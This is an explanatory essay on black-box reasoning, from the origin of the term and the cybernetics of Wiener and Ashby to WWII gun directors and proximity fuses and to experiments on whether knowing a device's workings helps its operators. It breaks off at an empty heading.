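# Black Boxes: When Is It Enough to Know What a System Does Without Knowing How It Works?

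## What is a black box, and where does the idea come from?

A black box is a system that someone describes only by what goes into it and what comes out, leaving out the parts inside and how they work together. Engineers treat transistors and engines this way, and behaviourist psychologists treated the mind this way. Computer scientists use the term for programs, including artificial intelligence systems whose workings neither users nor outside observers can follow. An airliner's flight recorder is also called a black box, but in a different sense. According to the entry *black box* (2020) on the etymology site Wordorigins, the recorder got its name from the time when electronic devices came in black metal housings.

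People rely on such descriptions every day. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gives the example of a child learning to open a door. The child moves the handle, watches the latch, and learns to control the latch with the handle without seeing the mechanism that connects them. This kind of knowledge is enough for opening doors, but philosophers and engineers disagree about what else it is enough for, particularly controlling a complicated machine or trusting one where a mistake would kill people.

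### The basic terms

A toaster's inputs are the bread, the dial setting and the push on the lever, and its main output is toast. An owner who tries every setting and writes down how brown the bread comes out has an input-output description, a statement of which outputs follow which inputs, without an explanation of what produces them. The toaster's internals are its parts, such as the heating wires, the timer and the catch that holds the lever down, and the connections between them.

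A repairer who uses the wiring diagram to work out how long the current will flow at setting four is treating the toaster as a white box, a system whose internal structure the describer knows and uses. For most owners the toaster is a grey box, a system known in part, because they can see the wires glow through the slot but could not say what ends the toasting. The colour depends more on how someone describes the machine than on the machine itself. The same repairer treats the toaster as a black box at breakfast, when she turns the dial to three without thinking about the diagram.

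A toaster that works by a plain timer will brown a second slice more than the first at the same setting, because the wires and casing start hot. The toaster's state has changed. A system's state is whatever in its present condition determines, along with the coming inputs, what it will do next. A table that lists one shade of brown for each setting is therefore wrong, but the owner can correct it without opening the toaster by adding that a slice made soon after another comes out darker. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's definition of a black box allows for this by using past inputs in place of the state that the observer cannot see. In the 1961 preface to the second edition of his *Cybernetics* (1948), he defines a black box as a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input, and about whose structure we need not have any information.

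### Three reasons for leaving the inside out

The inside of a black box may be unknown. Wiener describes a black box as an "as yet unanalyzed" system, which leaves open that somebody will analyse it later. The inside may also be inaccessible. In his preface, Ashby introduces black box theory as the case where not all of a system can be observed directly. Wiener had met an extreme example during the war, when he tried to predict the flight of enemy pilots whom no one on the ground could see or question. Finally, the inside may be irrelevant to the purpose. The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge made this the defining feature in *A General Black Box Theory* (1963), which treats the box's materials and structure as "altogether irrelevant". A software tester who has the source code but checks only whether the program returns the right answers is taking a similar approach.

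It matters which of these reasons applies, because each stops applying under different conditions. Ignorance may end when somebody investigates. An inaccessible mechanism stays that way until someone captures the aeroplane or invents an instrument to examine it. Irrelevance depends on what the person wants, so it can end suddenly. A toaster's owner has no interest in the catch until the lever will not stay down.

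### From circuit theory to radar

The practice is older than the name. In 1921 Franz Breisig described a class of electrical circuits by their voltage equations alone, and the circuit theorist Vitold Belevitch later picked this out as an early case of input-output thinking. The circuits in question have four terminals, two for the incoming signal and two for the outgoing one. In the modern textbook form, for a circuit that responds in proportion to its input and contains no power source of its own, the description is:

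V₁ = Z₁₁I₁ + Z₁₂I₂
V₂ = Z₂₁I₁ + Z₂₂I₂

Here V₁ and I₁ are the voltage and current at the input terminals, and V₂ and I₂ are those at the output. An engineer can find the four Z values at any given frequency from measurements at the terminals. If nothing is connected to the output, I₂ is zero, and Z₁₁ is V₁ divided by I₁. The other three values come from similar measurements. However many components the circuit contains, the engineer can use these values to predict what it will do when joined to another circuit.

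Between 1926 and 1941, Wilhelm Cauer worked backwards from the transfer function, the rule that turns a circuit's incoming signal into its outgoing one, and looked for circuits that would produce it. The term "black-box analysis" for this work came from later writers.

Physicists adopted the method later, and reluctantly. *Pragmatism at War*, by the historian of science Peter Galison (2001), describes how American radar work brought them together with radio engineers after Pearl Harbor. Ordinary radio parts were useless for the new short-wave radars, because a wire about as long as the wave acts as an antenna. The engineers needed hollow copper boxes, slits and cylinders instead, and they needed physicists to tell them how these would behave. The physicists first tried to calculate the electric and magnetic fields at every point inside. But the shapes were too complicated, and by the time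 someone had understood one, the engineers had two new ones.

The engineers already had a way around this. According to Galison, a radio engineer replaced a loudspeaker, on paper, with an "equivalent circuit" that had the same relation between input and output, and ignored what happened in between, such as how the loudspeaker's cardboard vibrated. Radar physicists in the United States and Japan learned to do the same with their copper volumes. After the war, two of them, Julian Schwinger and Shin'ichiro Tomonaga, applied the method to particle physics. They concentrated on describing particles at some distance from a collision instead of following the collision itself in full detail.

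Wiener, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stated the principle in a letter of June 1942, cited in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994). He wrote that in communication engineering, people specify what an instrument has to do between its four terminals before anyone considers what is actually in the box. These are Breisig's four terminals, which also appear in Wiener's 1961 definition. The letter adds an order of work, in which the input-output description comes first, as a specification, and the internals are whatever satisfies it.

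### Where the name comes from

Historians do not agree on a single origin for the term. The interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) dates it to the radar work of the Second World War, when it meant that a circuit performed in a certain way and its user did not need to know its layout. Galison has traced the term's popularity to MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which kept amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. Another possible origin dates from September 1940, when a British delegation under Henry Tizard took the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful waves a few centimetres long, to the United States. Borbach notes in *Delay* that it travelled in an inconspicuous black box.

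The phrase is older than either. The Wordorigins entry quotes a 1932 magazine article about the USS *Utah*, an old battleship that the navy had converted into a crewless target. An operator on a nearby destroyer steered it from "a little black box" with keys like those of a typewriter. Newspapers of 1936 and 1937 used the same words for a device that scored practice bombing and for a police radio transmitter. In all these cases the phrase referred to a physical box. For the abstract sense, in which a black box need not be a physical box, the entry cites a 1949 article on the transistor in the *Bell System Technical Journal*. In it, R. M. Ryder and R. J. Kircher point out that any "black box" with the same electrical behaviour at its terminals would act in the same way.

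This evidence fits a gradual change of meaning better than a single coinage. Users who did not understand the device in the black case came to use "black box" for any device they did not have to understand. The magnetron's box may have helped, but its colour does not explain the theory about inputs and outputs. In *Building the Black Box*, a history of the concept, Petrick (2020) writes that engineers described it first and cyberneticians adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s. (Cybernetics was Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.) Ashby's journal supports that order. In January 1951, two years after the transistor article, he recorded that Wiener had visited the Burden Neurological Institute in England and talked about "the problem of the black box", which was how to feed inputs to a box of unknown contents, observe its outputs and deduce a machine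 that performs equally well.

By then the idea had spread from circuits to minds. In November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring had asked Wiener whether mental functions, too, could be modelled with circuits and measured from the outside. Boring described the brain as a mysterious box with binding posts and knobs and, according to Najafi and Galison, gave Wiener a list of 14 psychological properties to work through.

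### Opening boxes, and copying them

A year after Boring set out his approach, Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published *The Role of Models in Science* (1945). Shalizi's introduction to the paper, *Opening a Closed Box*, calls it one of the first self-conscious accounts of how and why scientists use models. The paper starts from the claim, quoted in Podnieks's *Philosophy of Modeling* (2018), that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough for anyone to grasp or control without abstraction. Scientists replace the part that interests them with a model of similar but simpler structure.

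Rosenblueth and Wiener distinguish closed boxes from open ones. In a closed-box problem, the investigator looks for the relation between a limited set of input and output variables. In an open-box problem, the investigator also considers the structure between them. They regard the difference as one of degree. Every scientific problem begins as a closed box, because people at first recognise only a few of the variables that matter, and science advances by opening the boxes step by step. Opening a box usually means dividing it into smaller ones, some of which scientists may deliberately leave closed because only their function matters. In the toaster, the first step would separate the timer from the heating wires, and whether to open the timer as well would depend on the question being studied.

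Much of what science counts as opening a black box involves proposing what is inside and testing the proposal against what can be observed from outside, rather than looking inside directly. Podnieks contrasts models of this kind, in which scientists place unobserved structures such as atoms or quarks behind what they observe, with the simplifying models that Rosenblueth and Wiener emphasise.

In 1956, Ashby devoted a whole chapter to black boxes, including a method for investigating them. He concluded that "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes", so opening one reveals more boxes inside. In his example, a bicycle's rider can see every link from pedal to wheel, but not the forces between the metal's atoms that hold each link together.

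The idea that opening a black box always reveals more black boxes is close to what Rosenblueth and Wiener had said about compartments within compartments, and it is hard to deny. But opening the first box can still be useful. A mechanic who knows about chains and sprockets can put a slipped chain back, and knowing about interatomic forces would not help with the repair. The usefulness of opening one layer therefore doesn't show that opening the next is worth the trouble.

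In his 1961 preface, Wiener turned to copying black boxes instead of opening them. He wanted to imitate a black box by combining white boxes, which are networks an engineer has built to a definite plan to produce a chosen relation between input and output. In a linear system, the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each, so an engineer can test one pure frequency at a time and add up the results. Many devices are not linear, including most amplifiers when driven hard, and for these Wiener proposed random electrical noise as the test signal.

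The procedure runs as follows. Feed the same noise into the black box, whose output is y, and into the white boxes, whose outputs are w₁, w₂ and so on. The engineer has designed the white boxes so that the product of any two different outputs averages to zero, and the square of each averages to one. The weight that white box n should have in the imitation is then

cₙ = average of (y × wₙ),

and the sum c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … is the imitation. For any fixed number of white boxes, no other choice of weights gives a smaller mean squared error. With suitable feedback the white boxes can even adjust their own weights until together they form what Wiener calls an operational equivalent of the black box, although its internal structure "may be vastly different". The copy is a success of behaviour only. Someone who owns it can predict the black box, within the error that remains, and still has no idea how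 the original works.

Bunge's 1963 paper completed the early theory by making it general. He required no particular variables or laws and assumed little more than that an input comes before its output, so that the same scheme would cover a circuit, an organism or an economy. He also sorted questions about a box into three problems, the hardest of which is finding out what kind of system is inside.

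### Four aims

These writers wanted black boxes for different purposes, and people in later disputes often confuse those purposes. The radar engineer wanted to use a component, which meant getting the right output for a given input under the conditions it was built for. For the toaster, this means setting the dial to three and getting toast as brown as expected.

Controlling a system requires more, because the controller has to keep the output where it should be while other things vary, as when the bread is frozen or the toaster is still hot. Control was the aim closest to Ashby's own. He wrote in his preface that the purpose of the whole book was to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism.

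Trusting a system means relying on it without checking each result, perhaps in conditions where nobody has tried it. Someone who leaves the kitchen while the toaster is on trusts it not to start a fire. A hundred good slices of toast are some evidence that it won't, but they are mainly evidence that it toasts bread well.

Rosenblueth and Wiener had explanation in mind when they identified the progress of science with opening boxes. Explaining why the second slice of toast is darker means identifying what in the toaster makes it so. The rule that second slices are darker doesn't identify the cause, but it is all the owner needs in order to turn the dial down. A physicist who could fully explain how the wires heat might still burn the toast in an unfamiliar kitchen.

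## How did gunners use directors and proximity fuses they did not understand?

Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War relied on two devices that few of them could have explained. The gun director calculated where to point the guns. The proximity fuse, a small radio set in the nose of a shell, detonated the shell when it came close to an aircraft. Crews treated both as black boxes, and using them, they needed far fewer shells than before to bring down an aircraft.

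Gunners needed help because shells are slow. An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second moves 2 kilometres during a shell's 20-second flight, so the gunner has to aim at the point the aircraft will have reached when the shell arrives. That point is hard to find because its distance depends on the shell's time of flight, which in turn depends on the distance. Suppose an aircraft is 8 kilometres away and flying directly away from a gun whose shells average 400 metres a second. A shell takes 20 seconds to reach 8 kilometres, but by then the aircraft is at 10. A shell takes 25 seconds to reach 10 kilometres, and by then the aircraft is at 10.5. Repeating the calculation brings the answer to about 26.7 seconds and 10.7 kilometres. In practice the shell also slows down and falls as it flies, the aircraft usually crosses the line of fire, and a ship's guns roll with the ship.

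The shell also had to burst at the right moment. According to *Deadly Accuracy*, an *Invention & Technology* article on the history of the proximity fuse, gunners before 1943 either set a clockwork fuse by hand for the estimated time of flight or used an impact fuse and hoped for a direct hit. If a shell is travelling at 400 metres a second, a timing error of a tenth of a second moves the burst by 40 metres. It took about 2,400 time-fused rounds to bring down one aircraft.

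### What went into the director, and what came out

Crews using the United States Navy's Mark 37 system could leave much of the calculation to a machine. The system's director, a rotating station with sights and a rangefinder, sent its measurements to the Computer Mark 1, a mechanical calculator made of shafts, gears and cams. The army's directors, such as those made by the Sperry company, contained their own calculators. The navy manual's *Detailed Description* divides the computer's work among eight networks of mechanisms, which all ran at the same time.

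The crew measured the aircraft's range, bearing and angle of elevation. The control officer added a first estimate of its heading, speed and rate of climb. The computer also needed the ship's own course and speed.

Before it could use the bearing, the computer had to allow for the deck. The director turned in the plane of the deck and tilted with it, so its reading differed from the true horizontal bearing. A gyroscope that stayed level measured the tilt of the deck along the line to the target, L, and the tilt across that line, Zd. From these and the director's bearing, B′r, the computer found a correction:

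jB′r = K[Zd(L − L cos 2B′r) + K₁L × L sin 2B′r]

K and K₁ are constants that the designers built into the gearing. Adding jB′r to B′r gives the horizontal bearing. The designers replaced the exact equation, which would have required a long chain of mechanisms, with an approximation that a few multipliers and differential gears could solve. A man watching the dials would have had no reason to suspect this.

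The computer then calculated how fast the target's position was changing. For a stationary ship and a target on the surface, this takes only two formulas. A target moving at speed S, at an angle A to the line joining it to the ship, closes the range at S cos A and moves sideways at S sin A. In the manual's example, a target 20,000 yards away travels at 30 knots at an angle of 20 degrees. Two minutes later the range has fallen by about 1,900 yards and the bearing has changed by about 2 degrees. For an aircraft, the computer also had to calculate a vertical rate, and if the ship was moving, it had to include the ship's own motion in the rates.

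One of the computer's two uses for these rates was to turn the director so that the sights would follow the aircraft. If the control officer's estimates were wrong, the sights drifted off the target, the crew brought them back, and the computer used those corrections to revise its figures for speed, heading and climb. The crew therefore didn't need a good first guess, as long as they could see an error and reduce it. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering, quotes a 1945 description of such tracking by George Philbrick, a member of the American wartime committee on fire control, who wrote that the alignment error "serves as datum for its own annihilation".

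The computer also used the rates to predict how much range, elevation and bearing would change during the shell's flight, and corrected the result for the tilt of the guns and their distance from the director. From this it calculated the direction to turn the gun, the angle to raise it to, and the time to set on the fuse, and it sent these to the guns continuously. When the system was working normally, motors moved the guns and set the fuses.

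Each man needed to understand only a small part of the system. The pointer had to keep the sights on a moving aircraft in elevation, and the trainer had to do the same in bearing. The control officer had to judge an aircraft's heading and speed by eye, watch where the shells burst and order corrections. *FCS Mark37*, a handbook for the system, lists a separate fuse setter at the gun, who dealt with only one of the computer's three outputs.

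The division of labour was even plainer in the Sperry director. *Analog Computers*, an online account of the machine, describes dials with a central disc and a ring around it, each carrying a mark. The machine turned the disc, and an operator turned a handwheel to keep the ring's mark in line with the disc's. He could do this perfectly without knowing whether his dial showed altitude or an angle. Apart from following the aircraft through telescopes, this was all the crew did. The machine already had the values the men were feeding in, but it probably needed their force, because its delicate mechanism could turn a light disc but not the heavy gearing behind it. In the navy's computer, powered devices called follow-ups did this job.

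The navy did, however, want its computer operators to know something about how the machine worked. The *Detailed Description* recommends the theory to operators and calls it indispensable for anyone who tests, sets or maintains the machine. In one of its examples, an operator finds a crank set to "hand" when it should be on "auto". Switching it back at the wrong moment can make the outputs jump violently, which could injure the men at the guns. An operator who knows the mechanism can tell whether this will happen.

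### Wiener's attempt to predict the pilot

Directors like these predicted an aircraft's position by extending its present motion. If the pilot turned after the gun had fired, the shell went to the wrong place. Wiener began work on this problem in 1940, and he and the engineer Julian Bigelow built an experimental predictor at MIT meant to allow for such turns. They treated pilot and aircraft as one box whose visible output was its path. Wiener expected past swerves to give some warning of the next ones, because an aircraft takes time to respond to its controls and a pilot corrects its course in habitual ways.

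Let x(t) be the aircraft's distance to one side of its average course at time t. The predictor estimates where the aircraft will be α seconds later by taking a weighted sum of past values:

x̂(t + α) = ∫₀^∞ k(s) x(t − s) ds

The weights k(s) are the ones that make the average squared error as small as possible. To find them, the designer needs only the autocorrelation φ(τ), which is the average product of two values of x that lie τ seconds apart. The best weights satisfy

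φ(α + s) = ∫₀^∞ k(u) φ(s − u) du, for every s ≥ 0.

The pilot's intentions and the aircraft's controls do not appear in either equation. They matter only through the statistics of the path.

According to Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy*, visitors from the government's research committee saw Norbert Wiener's predictor working in July 1942 and found its one-second forecasts uncanny. But gunners needed forecasts 10 or 20 seconds ahead. When Wiener tried his method on records of real flights, it did little better than a simpler one that Hendrik Bode had devised at Bell Laboratories.

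Suppose, for example, that the autocorrelation of the swerves falls off as e^(−τ/T), with T equal to 5 seconds. The best forecast of the swerve α seconds ahead is the present swerve multiplied by e^(−α/T), which leaves a share of 1 − e^(−2α/T) of the variation unpredicted. That share is 33 per cent at one second ahead and 99.97 per cent at 20 seconds. At 20 seconds, the best forecast is that the aircraft will be back on its average course, and an ordinary director assumes much the same thing. The five seconds are only an illustration, but whenever the correlation between past and future swerves fades quickly, no weighting of past swerves can make the forecast accurate far ahead.

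Some knowledge of how the director worked would have been more useful. For instance, a gunner who knew that it assumed the target would fly in a straight line, and that a bomber had to fly steadily while its crew aimed their bombs, could tell when the prediction was worth firing on.

### A shell that needed no setting

The proximity fuse dealt with half of the gunners' problem, the timing of the burst, but it did not help them predict when an aircraft would turn.

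The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) of Johns Hopkins University took over the fuse's development in 1942. According to APL's own 1962 history of the project, the fuse was a radio transmitter and receiver with an amplifier, a battery and a detonator. The shock of firing broke a glass capsule of battery fluid, and the spin of the shell spread the fluid over the battery's plates. Within a fraction of a second, the fuse was transmitting a continuous radio wave, with the whole shell as its antenna.

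An aircraft in the path of this wave reflected some of it back. Because the shell and the aircraft were closing on each other, the reflected wave returned at a slightly higher frequency, and the two waves together produced a ripple, or beat, at the difference between them:

f_beat ≈ 2vf/c

Here v is the speed at which shell and target approach each other, f is the transmitter's frequency and c is the speed of light. *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, a history by NIST, the American standards agency that developed the related fuses for bombs and rockets, gives transmitting frequencies of 75 to 110 megahertz and a beat of a few hundred cycles a second. The beat grew stronger as the shell neared the aircraft. At about 70 feet it was strong enough to trip an electronic switch, which released a stored electric charge into a small detonator that set off the shell.

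The loader did not need to know any of this. The Bureau of Ordnance's *VT Fuzes for Projectiles and Spin-Stabilized Rockets* (1946), the navy's manual, explains that the fuse neither needed setting nor could be set, and that firing the shells took no special technique. ("VT" was the services' name for the fuse. APL expands it as "variable time", but the Bureau says the letters stood for nothing and the services chose them for secrecy.) The crew still needed the director to turn and raise the gun, and only its fuse time became unnecessary.

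The proximity fuse also made good aim more valuable. A time-fused shell burst at its set time wherever it was, while a proximity-fused shell burst only if it passed close to something that reflected radio waves. Gunners could see from time-fused bursts where their shells were going, even when their aim was badly wrong, but a proximity-fused shell that missed widely gave them no such guide. Partly for this reason, the Bureau recommended that ships use proximity fuses for only 50 to 75 per cent of their five-inch and three-inch rounds in average conditions. The remaining, time-fused rounds let the crew correct badly wrong aim, showed other ships where the target was and might deter an attacker.

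Crews also had to follow some rules. They could not use the fuse in a shell with a tracer, the burning compound that makes a shell's path visible. A round left in a very hot gun for more than 40 seconds would usually be a dud. The fuse would not work at close range because it armed only after 500 to 1,500 yards of flight, depending on the model. A gunner could obey these rules without knowing the reasons for them. Testers could have discovered the effect of tracers by firing shells with and without them, but they also knew that the flame leaves a trail of electrically charged gas that upsets the fuse. The same effect explains why fuses for rockets, which burn propellant as they fly, needed a much longer arming distance.

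### Accepting fuses by firing them

A fuse can be fired only once, so nobody could test one and then use it in battle. The makers fired a sample instead and judged the rest by the result. In October 1942 the factories were sending about 500 fuses a day to a naval depot in California. According to APL, the navy flew 10 per cent of each day's consignment to its proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia, for testing.

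The developers had already had to decide what counted as a fair test. In early trials they fired over water and let the surface trigger the fuse as the shell came down, which was convenient but did not represent an encounter with an aircraft. In April 1942 they fired at a full-sized aircraft target hung from a balloon, and later they strung chicken-wire copies of aircraft between towers. In August the cruiser *Cleveland* fired at pilotless aircraft over Chesapeake Bay and destroyed all of them on the first day (three according to APL, two according to Invention & Technology). Developers of the related fuses for bombs and rockets tested on a larger scale, dropping about 15,000 bombs and firing nearly 24,000 rockets, according to NIST.

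By 1946 the navy had a standard procedure for testing fuses at sea. Every three months each ship fired between 6 and 40 rounds from every lot of which it held at least 250 rounds. An officer recorded each round as a normal burst, a premature burst or a dud, and he used a printed table to decide when to stop. The test ended early if all of the first six rounds burst normally or if none of the first seven did. A lot of middling quality could require all 40 rounds, and it then needed at least 21 normal bursts to pass.

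That line was close to the navy's definition of a usable fuse. The Bureau of Ordnance says 65 to 90 per cent of new fuses burst normally, depending on the model, and treats a batch as unsatisfactory if fewer than 50 per cent do. It judged even a batch with a 50 per cent failure rate more effective than time fuses that all went off correctly, because a time fuse that worked perfectly still usually burst in the wrong place.

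The figure came from long flights over water, so it did not measure how often fuses would work against aircraft. About half the failures were premature bursts, and many of these fuses would have worked if they had met an aircraft earlier in their flight. The Bureau therefore expected better results at the ranges where ships fought. To make that adjustment, someone had to know when and why the fuses failed, as well as how often.

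Sample firing was also a poor way to establish safety, because APL's standard allowed no more than one burst at the muzzle in a million rounds, a rate far too low to check by firing a few hundred shells. The makers concentrated on the parts instead. Mercury in a tiny switch kept the fuse's firing circuit shorted until the spinning of the shell drove it through a porous wall. Inspectors took samples from each day's thousands of switches, spun them at the speed of a fired shell and timed the mercury's escape, then handled the switches roughly and X-rayed them. The crew could load the shells without worrying about the switch because people at the factory had looked inside samples of it.

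### How well the fuses did in combat

On 5 January 1943, off Guadalcanal, the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive-bomber with proximity-fused shells, the first such success of the war. The best numerical evidence comes from the rest of that year. According to Invention & Technology, proximity fuses made up 25 per cent of the anti-aircraft rounds that the navy's five-inch guns fired in 1943 and accounted for 51 per cent of the aircraft they shot down. The comparison per round is

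(51 ÷ 25) ÷ (49 ÷ 75) ≈ 3.1,

so a proximity-fused round was about three times as likely to bring down an aircraft. This was not a controlled experiment. Crews chose which shells to fire at which aircraft, and several guns often fired at the same one, so some of the difference may come from the way ships used the fuses.

The navy's test firings support a result of that size. The Bureau of Ordnance calculated that if half of the shells passed within 100 feet of the target, proximity fuses were four to six times as effective as time fuses, depending on how many of the proximity fuses worked. If half passed within 200 feet, they were two and a half to four times as effective. The Bureau found that combat reports were generally consistent with these figures. The magazine's claim that the fuses were six times as effective by the end of the war matches the Bureau's most favourable case, in which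 the shooting was accurate and 70 per cent of the fuses worked.

The fuse's success against German V-1 flying bombs over England is harder to measure, because the gunners there received new radar and a new director, Bell Laboratories' M9, in the same period. General George Patton said the "funny fuze" won the Battle of the Bulge, but his opinion is poor evidence of how much it contributed.

Users did not trust the fuses at first. NIST quotes the armed services' own summary, which says they initially believed the bomb and rocket versions had very limited uses, were unsafe and often failed. Users changed their minds after seeing what the fuses did in combat, though few of them had learned any radio engineering in the meantime.

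### Who had to open the box, and when

Gunners could use equipment they did not understand because other people understood it well, and some of those people were close by. Three APL scientists, newly commissioned as naval lieutenants, went with the first 5,000 fused shells to the Pacific, where ships' crews began training as soon as the shells arrived. The army sent 200 officers and men to the laboratories to learn how the fuses worked and how to handle them.

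The first fuses issued were only partly effective against aircraft flying low over the sea, because waves also reflect radio signals, and the designers had to change the fuse's internal workings. When a shell flew low over a rough sea, the waves could trip the switch repeatedly while the fuse was still charging. Each time, the fuse lost its stored charge, so it never built up enough to fire the detonator. A gunner who saw a shell fail to burst could not have told from that alone whether the cause was the waves, a cracked tube or a dead battery, and he could have done nothing about any of them. The designers added a circuit that made the fuse less sensitive to steady signals like those from waves while keeping most of its response to an aircraft.

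The Allies also took care to keep the enemy from learning how the fuse worked. Gunners did not need to know its frequency, but an enemy who knew it could try to jam the fuse or set it off early. Allied commanders therefore restricted the fuse to use over water, where nobody was likely to recover a dud, and did not approve it for use against ground targets in Europe until October 1944. German troops collected fragments during the Battle of the Bulge, but according to Invention & Technology they could not piece them together before the war ended. The navy also issued some models that differed only in frequency, as a precaution against jamming.

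Ships' crews had to maintain their fire-control computers, but they did not repair fuses. If a batch of fuses tested badly during the war, the ship could exchange its ammunition, and only authorised depots could replace the fuses in shells. This suited a cheap device made by the million. A fire-control computer was too big and valuable to throw away, and it might break down far from port. Someone on board had to be able to trace a wrong answer to a slipped clamp, a bent shaft or a stuck gear, so the navy required its maintenance men to study the *Detailed Description*.

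Ashby gives an example that falls between the two. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective, someone sometimes had to decide whether to send it back for repair or scrap it without opening it. That person could try different inputs and note which outputs were wrong. This would show that the sight was faulty, but not whether it was worth repairing, because that depended on what was broken inside and how much it would cost to mend. The wrong outputs could guide the decision only if someone had already opened other bomb-sights and recorded which faults produced which errors. A clerk could then use that record to make a sensible decision about a sealed sight.

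## Do people operate a device better when they know how it works?

Experimental results are mixed. People who have learned how the parts of a simple machine connect work out what to do faster when the machine is new to them or partly broken. With practice, people who know nothing about how it works inside largely catch up. In some tests, people who could see the internals made certain mistakes more often than those who could not.

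In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, the psychologists Kieras and Bovair (1983) started from two intuitions that they considered equally strong. One is that knowing how a machine works must greatly help its user. The other is that it hardly matters, since almost everyone can make a telephone call but very few people know how the telephone network works.

### A control panel from Star Trek

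The device was a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights, and the task was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people took part, in two groups of 20. The rote group learned only which controls to operate in which order, so for them the panel was a black box.

The other group first learned how the device supposedly worked. The panel fired the "phasers", or energy weapons, of the starship in the television series *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to a booster and then to two accumulators, one main and one secondary, which stored it. The knob connected one accumulator to the weapon, and that accumulator's button fired it. Three lights showed whether power was reaching the system, the booster and the main accumulator, and the fourth flashed when the weapon fired. The secondary accumulator had no light. Everyone in this group had to answer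 every question in a quiz about the mechanism correctly before going on.

Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Some malfunctions left another way to fire, while others required the user to report a fault and shut the system down.

The group that knew the mechanism took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group. This saved about 760 seconds over all ten procedures, but learning the mechanism had taken 1,141 seconds, so the group was still more than six minutes behind. Kieras (1985) later summarized the project in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions* and called the time spent and the time saved roughly equal, which understates the difference in the original figures. He added that nobody had tried to make the teaching material efficient.

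About four-fifths of the saving came from three procedures: the first that participants learned, and the first two in which an accumulator had failed and the user had to switch to the other one. People who knew that there were two stores of power could see why the switch worked, while the rote group had to memorise a longer and apparently arbitrary sequence. The groups did not differ reliably on the other seven procedures.

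A week later, 79 per cent of the informed group's attempts were correct, against 71 per cent of the rote group's. Both groups nearly always managed normal operation with the main accumulator (99 and 95 per cent). When the secondary accumulator had failed, all 18 people in the informed group who had returned for the test got the procedure right, compared with 12 of the 19 in the rote group.

The informed group was also better at improving on what it had been taught. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made four of the procedures wasteful. One required users to set the knob and press the firing button even when the booster's light had already shown that nothing could work. A week after training, the informed group took the short cut 48 per cent of the time and the rote group 16 per cent.

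### Working it out by trial and error

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the informed group did better because its members could work out the procedures from the mechanism, and so reconstruct any step they forgot. To check this, they gave the panel to ten new people, five of whom had learned the mechanism, and asked them to find the procedures themselves while thinking aloud.

The five who knew the mechanism took an average of 7.4 actions to fire the weapon for the first time, using a route with a minimum of seven. Four of the other five found the shorter, five-action route first, but took an average of 26 actions to find it. When the panel began to malfunction, the informed group averaged about 9 actions per fault on the first run through, and the rote group about 23.

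The rote group was down to about 8 actions by its third run, the same as the informed group on its second. Its members had learned what the panel did by trying things and watching the lights, much as Ashby's child learns to use a door handle. Some decided the panel was behaving at random or the experimenters were tricking them, and one wanted to throw the machine out of the window. Three of the five were still hesitating or making mistakes when their time ran out.

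This experiment was small, but it suggests that knowing the mechanism helps mainly by reducing trial and error. Trial and error was safe here because a wrong button did no harm and the user could always try another. A user may not get 26 attempts with a device on which a wrong action can be fatal.

### Which facts about the inside are useful

The *Star Trek* story could have helped just by making the task more interesting, so a third experiment separated the story and its invented physics from the facts about how the controls and components were connected. Kieras reports in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that only the facts about connections helped. General principles of how such systems work did not help, because nobody could work out from them which switch to use.

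He then wrote a computer program that used only the block diagram and some simple rules about the flow of power. It looked for a path from the power source to the weapon, listed the control settings that would open the path, and looked for another path if the first one failed. The program accounted for a reasonable part of the variation in how long people paused between actions, which is some evidence that they reasoned in a similar way.

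Kieras concluded from these results that teaching people how a device works is useful under two conditions. The knowledge has to be specific enough for the user to infer the exact procedure, and the user has to gain something by inferring it instead of memorising it. The telephone doesn't meet the second condition because dialling is so easy to learn. Text editors often don't meet the first. Other psychologists had tried to show that understanding an editor helped people to use it, and had almost always failed. Kieras suggests that they probably taught principles that were too general, and that many commands are arbitrary anyway. For example, computer science can't explain why a designer chose the letters "EUN" as the command for leaving a program.

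The same reasoning applies to repair work. According to Kieras, the armed services have commonly found that courses in electronics theory are of little or no use for finding faults, even in complex equipment. A technician who replaces whole modules needs to know which module feeds which. Ohm's law becomes useful only when he has to find the faulty component inside a module.

### Mistakes that knowledge did not prevent

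Most of these results fit the hypothesis that knowing the internals helps more with faults than with routine use, but one malfunction was an exception. The weapon itself was broken. The main accumulator's light was on, which showed that power was reaching it, so if the weapon still would not fire, there was no point in trying the other accumulator. The informed group had learned enough to work this out, but a week after training only 2 of its 18 members responded correctly, compared with 4 of the 19 in the rote group. Most people in both groups had adopted the rule of thumb of trying the other accumulator whenever the first one failed.

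The informed group was also much more likely than the rote group to give up without pressing the firing button. This mistake made up 28 per cent of the informed group's errors and 5 per cent of the rote group's, or roughly 49 cases against 15. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing the mechanism can impair some parts of a person's performance. They do not explain this error, but people who think they can tell a machine's condition from its lights have less reason to test it by pressing the button.

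Electronics experts made a similar mistake in another of Kieras's studies, in which people operated equipment from written instructions. The experts were about a third faster than other people overall, and they could work some unfamiliar devices with no instructions. But when one version of the instructions let them skip the details, many tried to operate a laboratory stimulator after reading only a statement of the task. They plugged a lamp into the wrong socket, then spent a long time trying to make it work. Their general knowledge of electronics was no substitute for knowing how that device was connected.

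### Apartment prices

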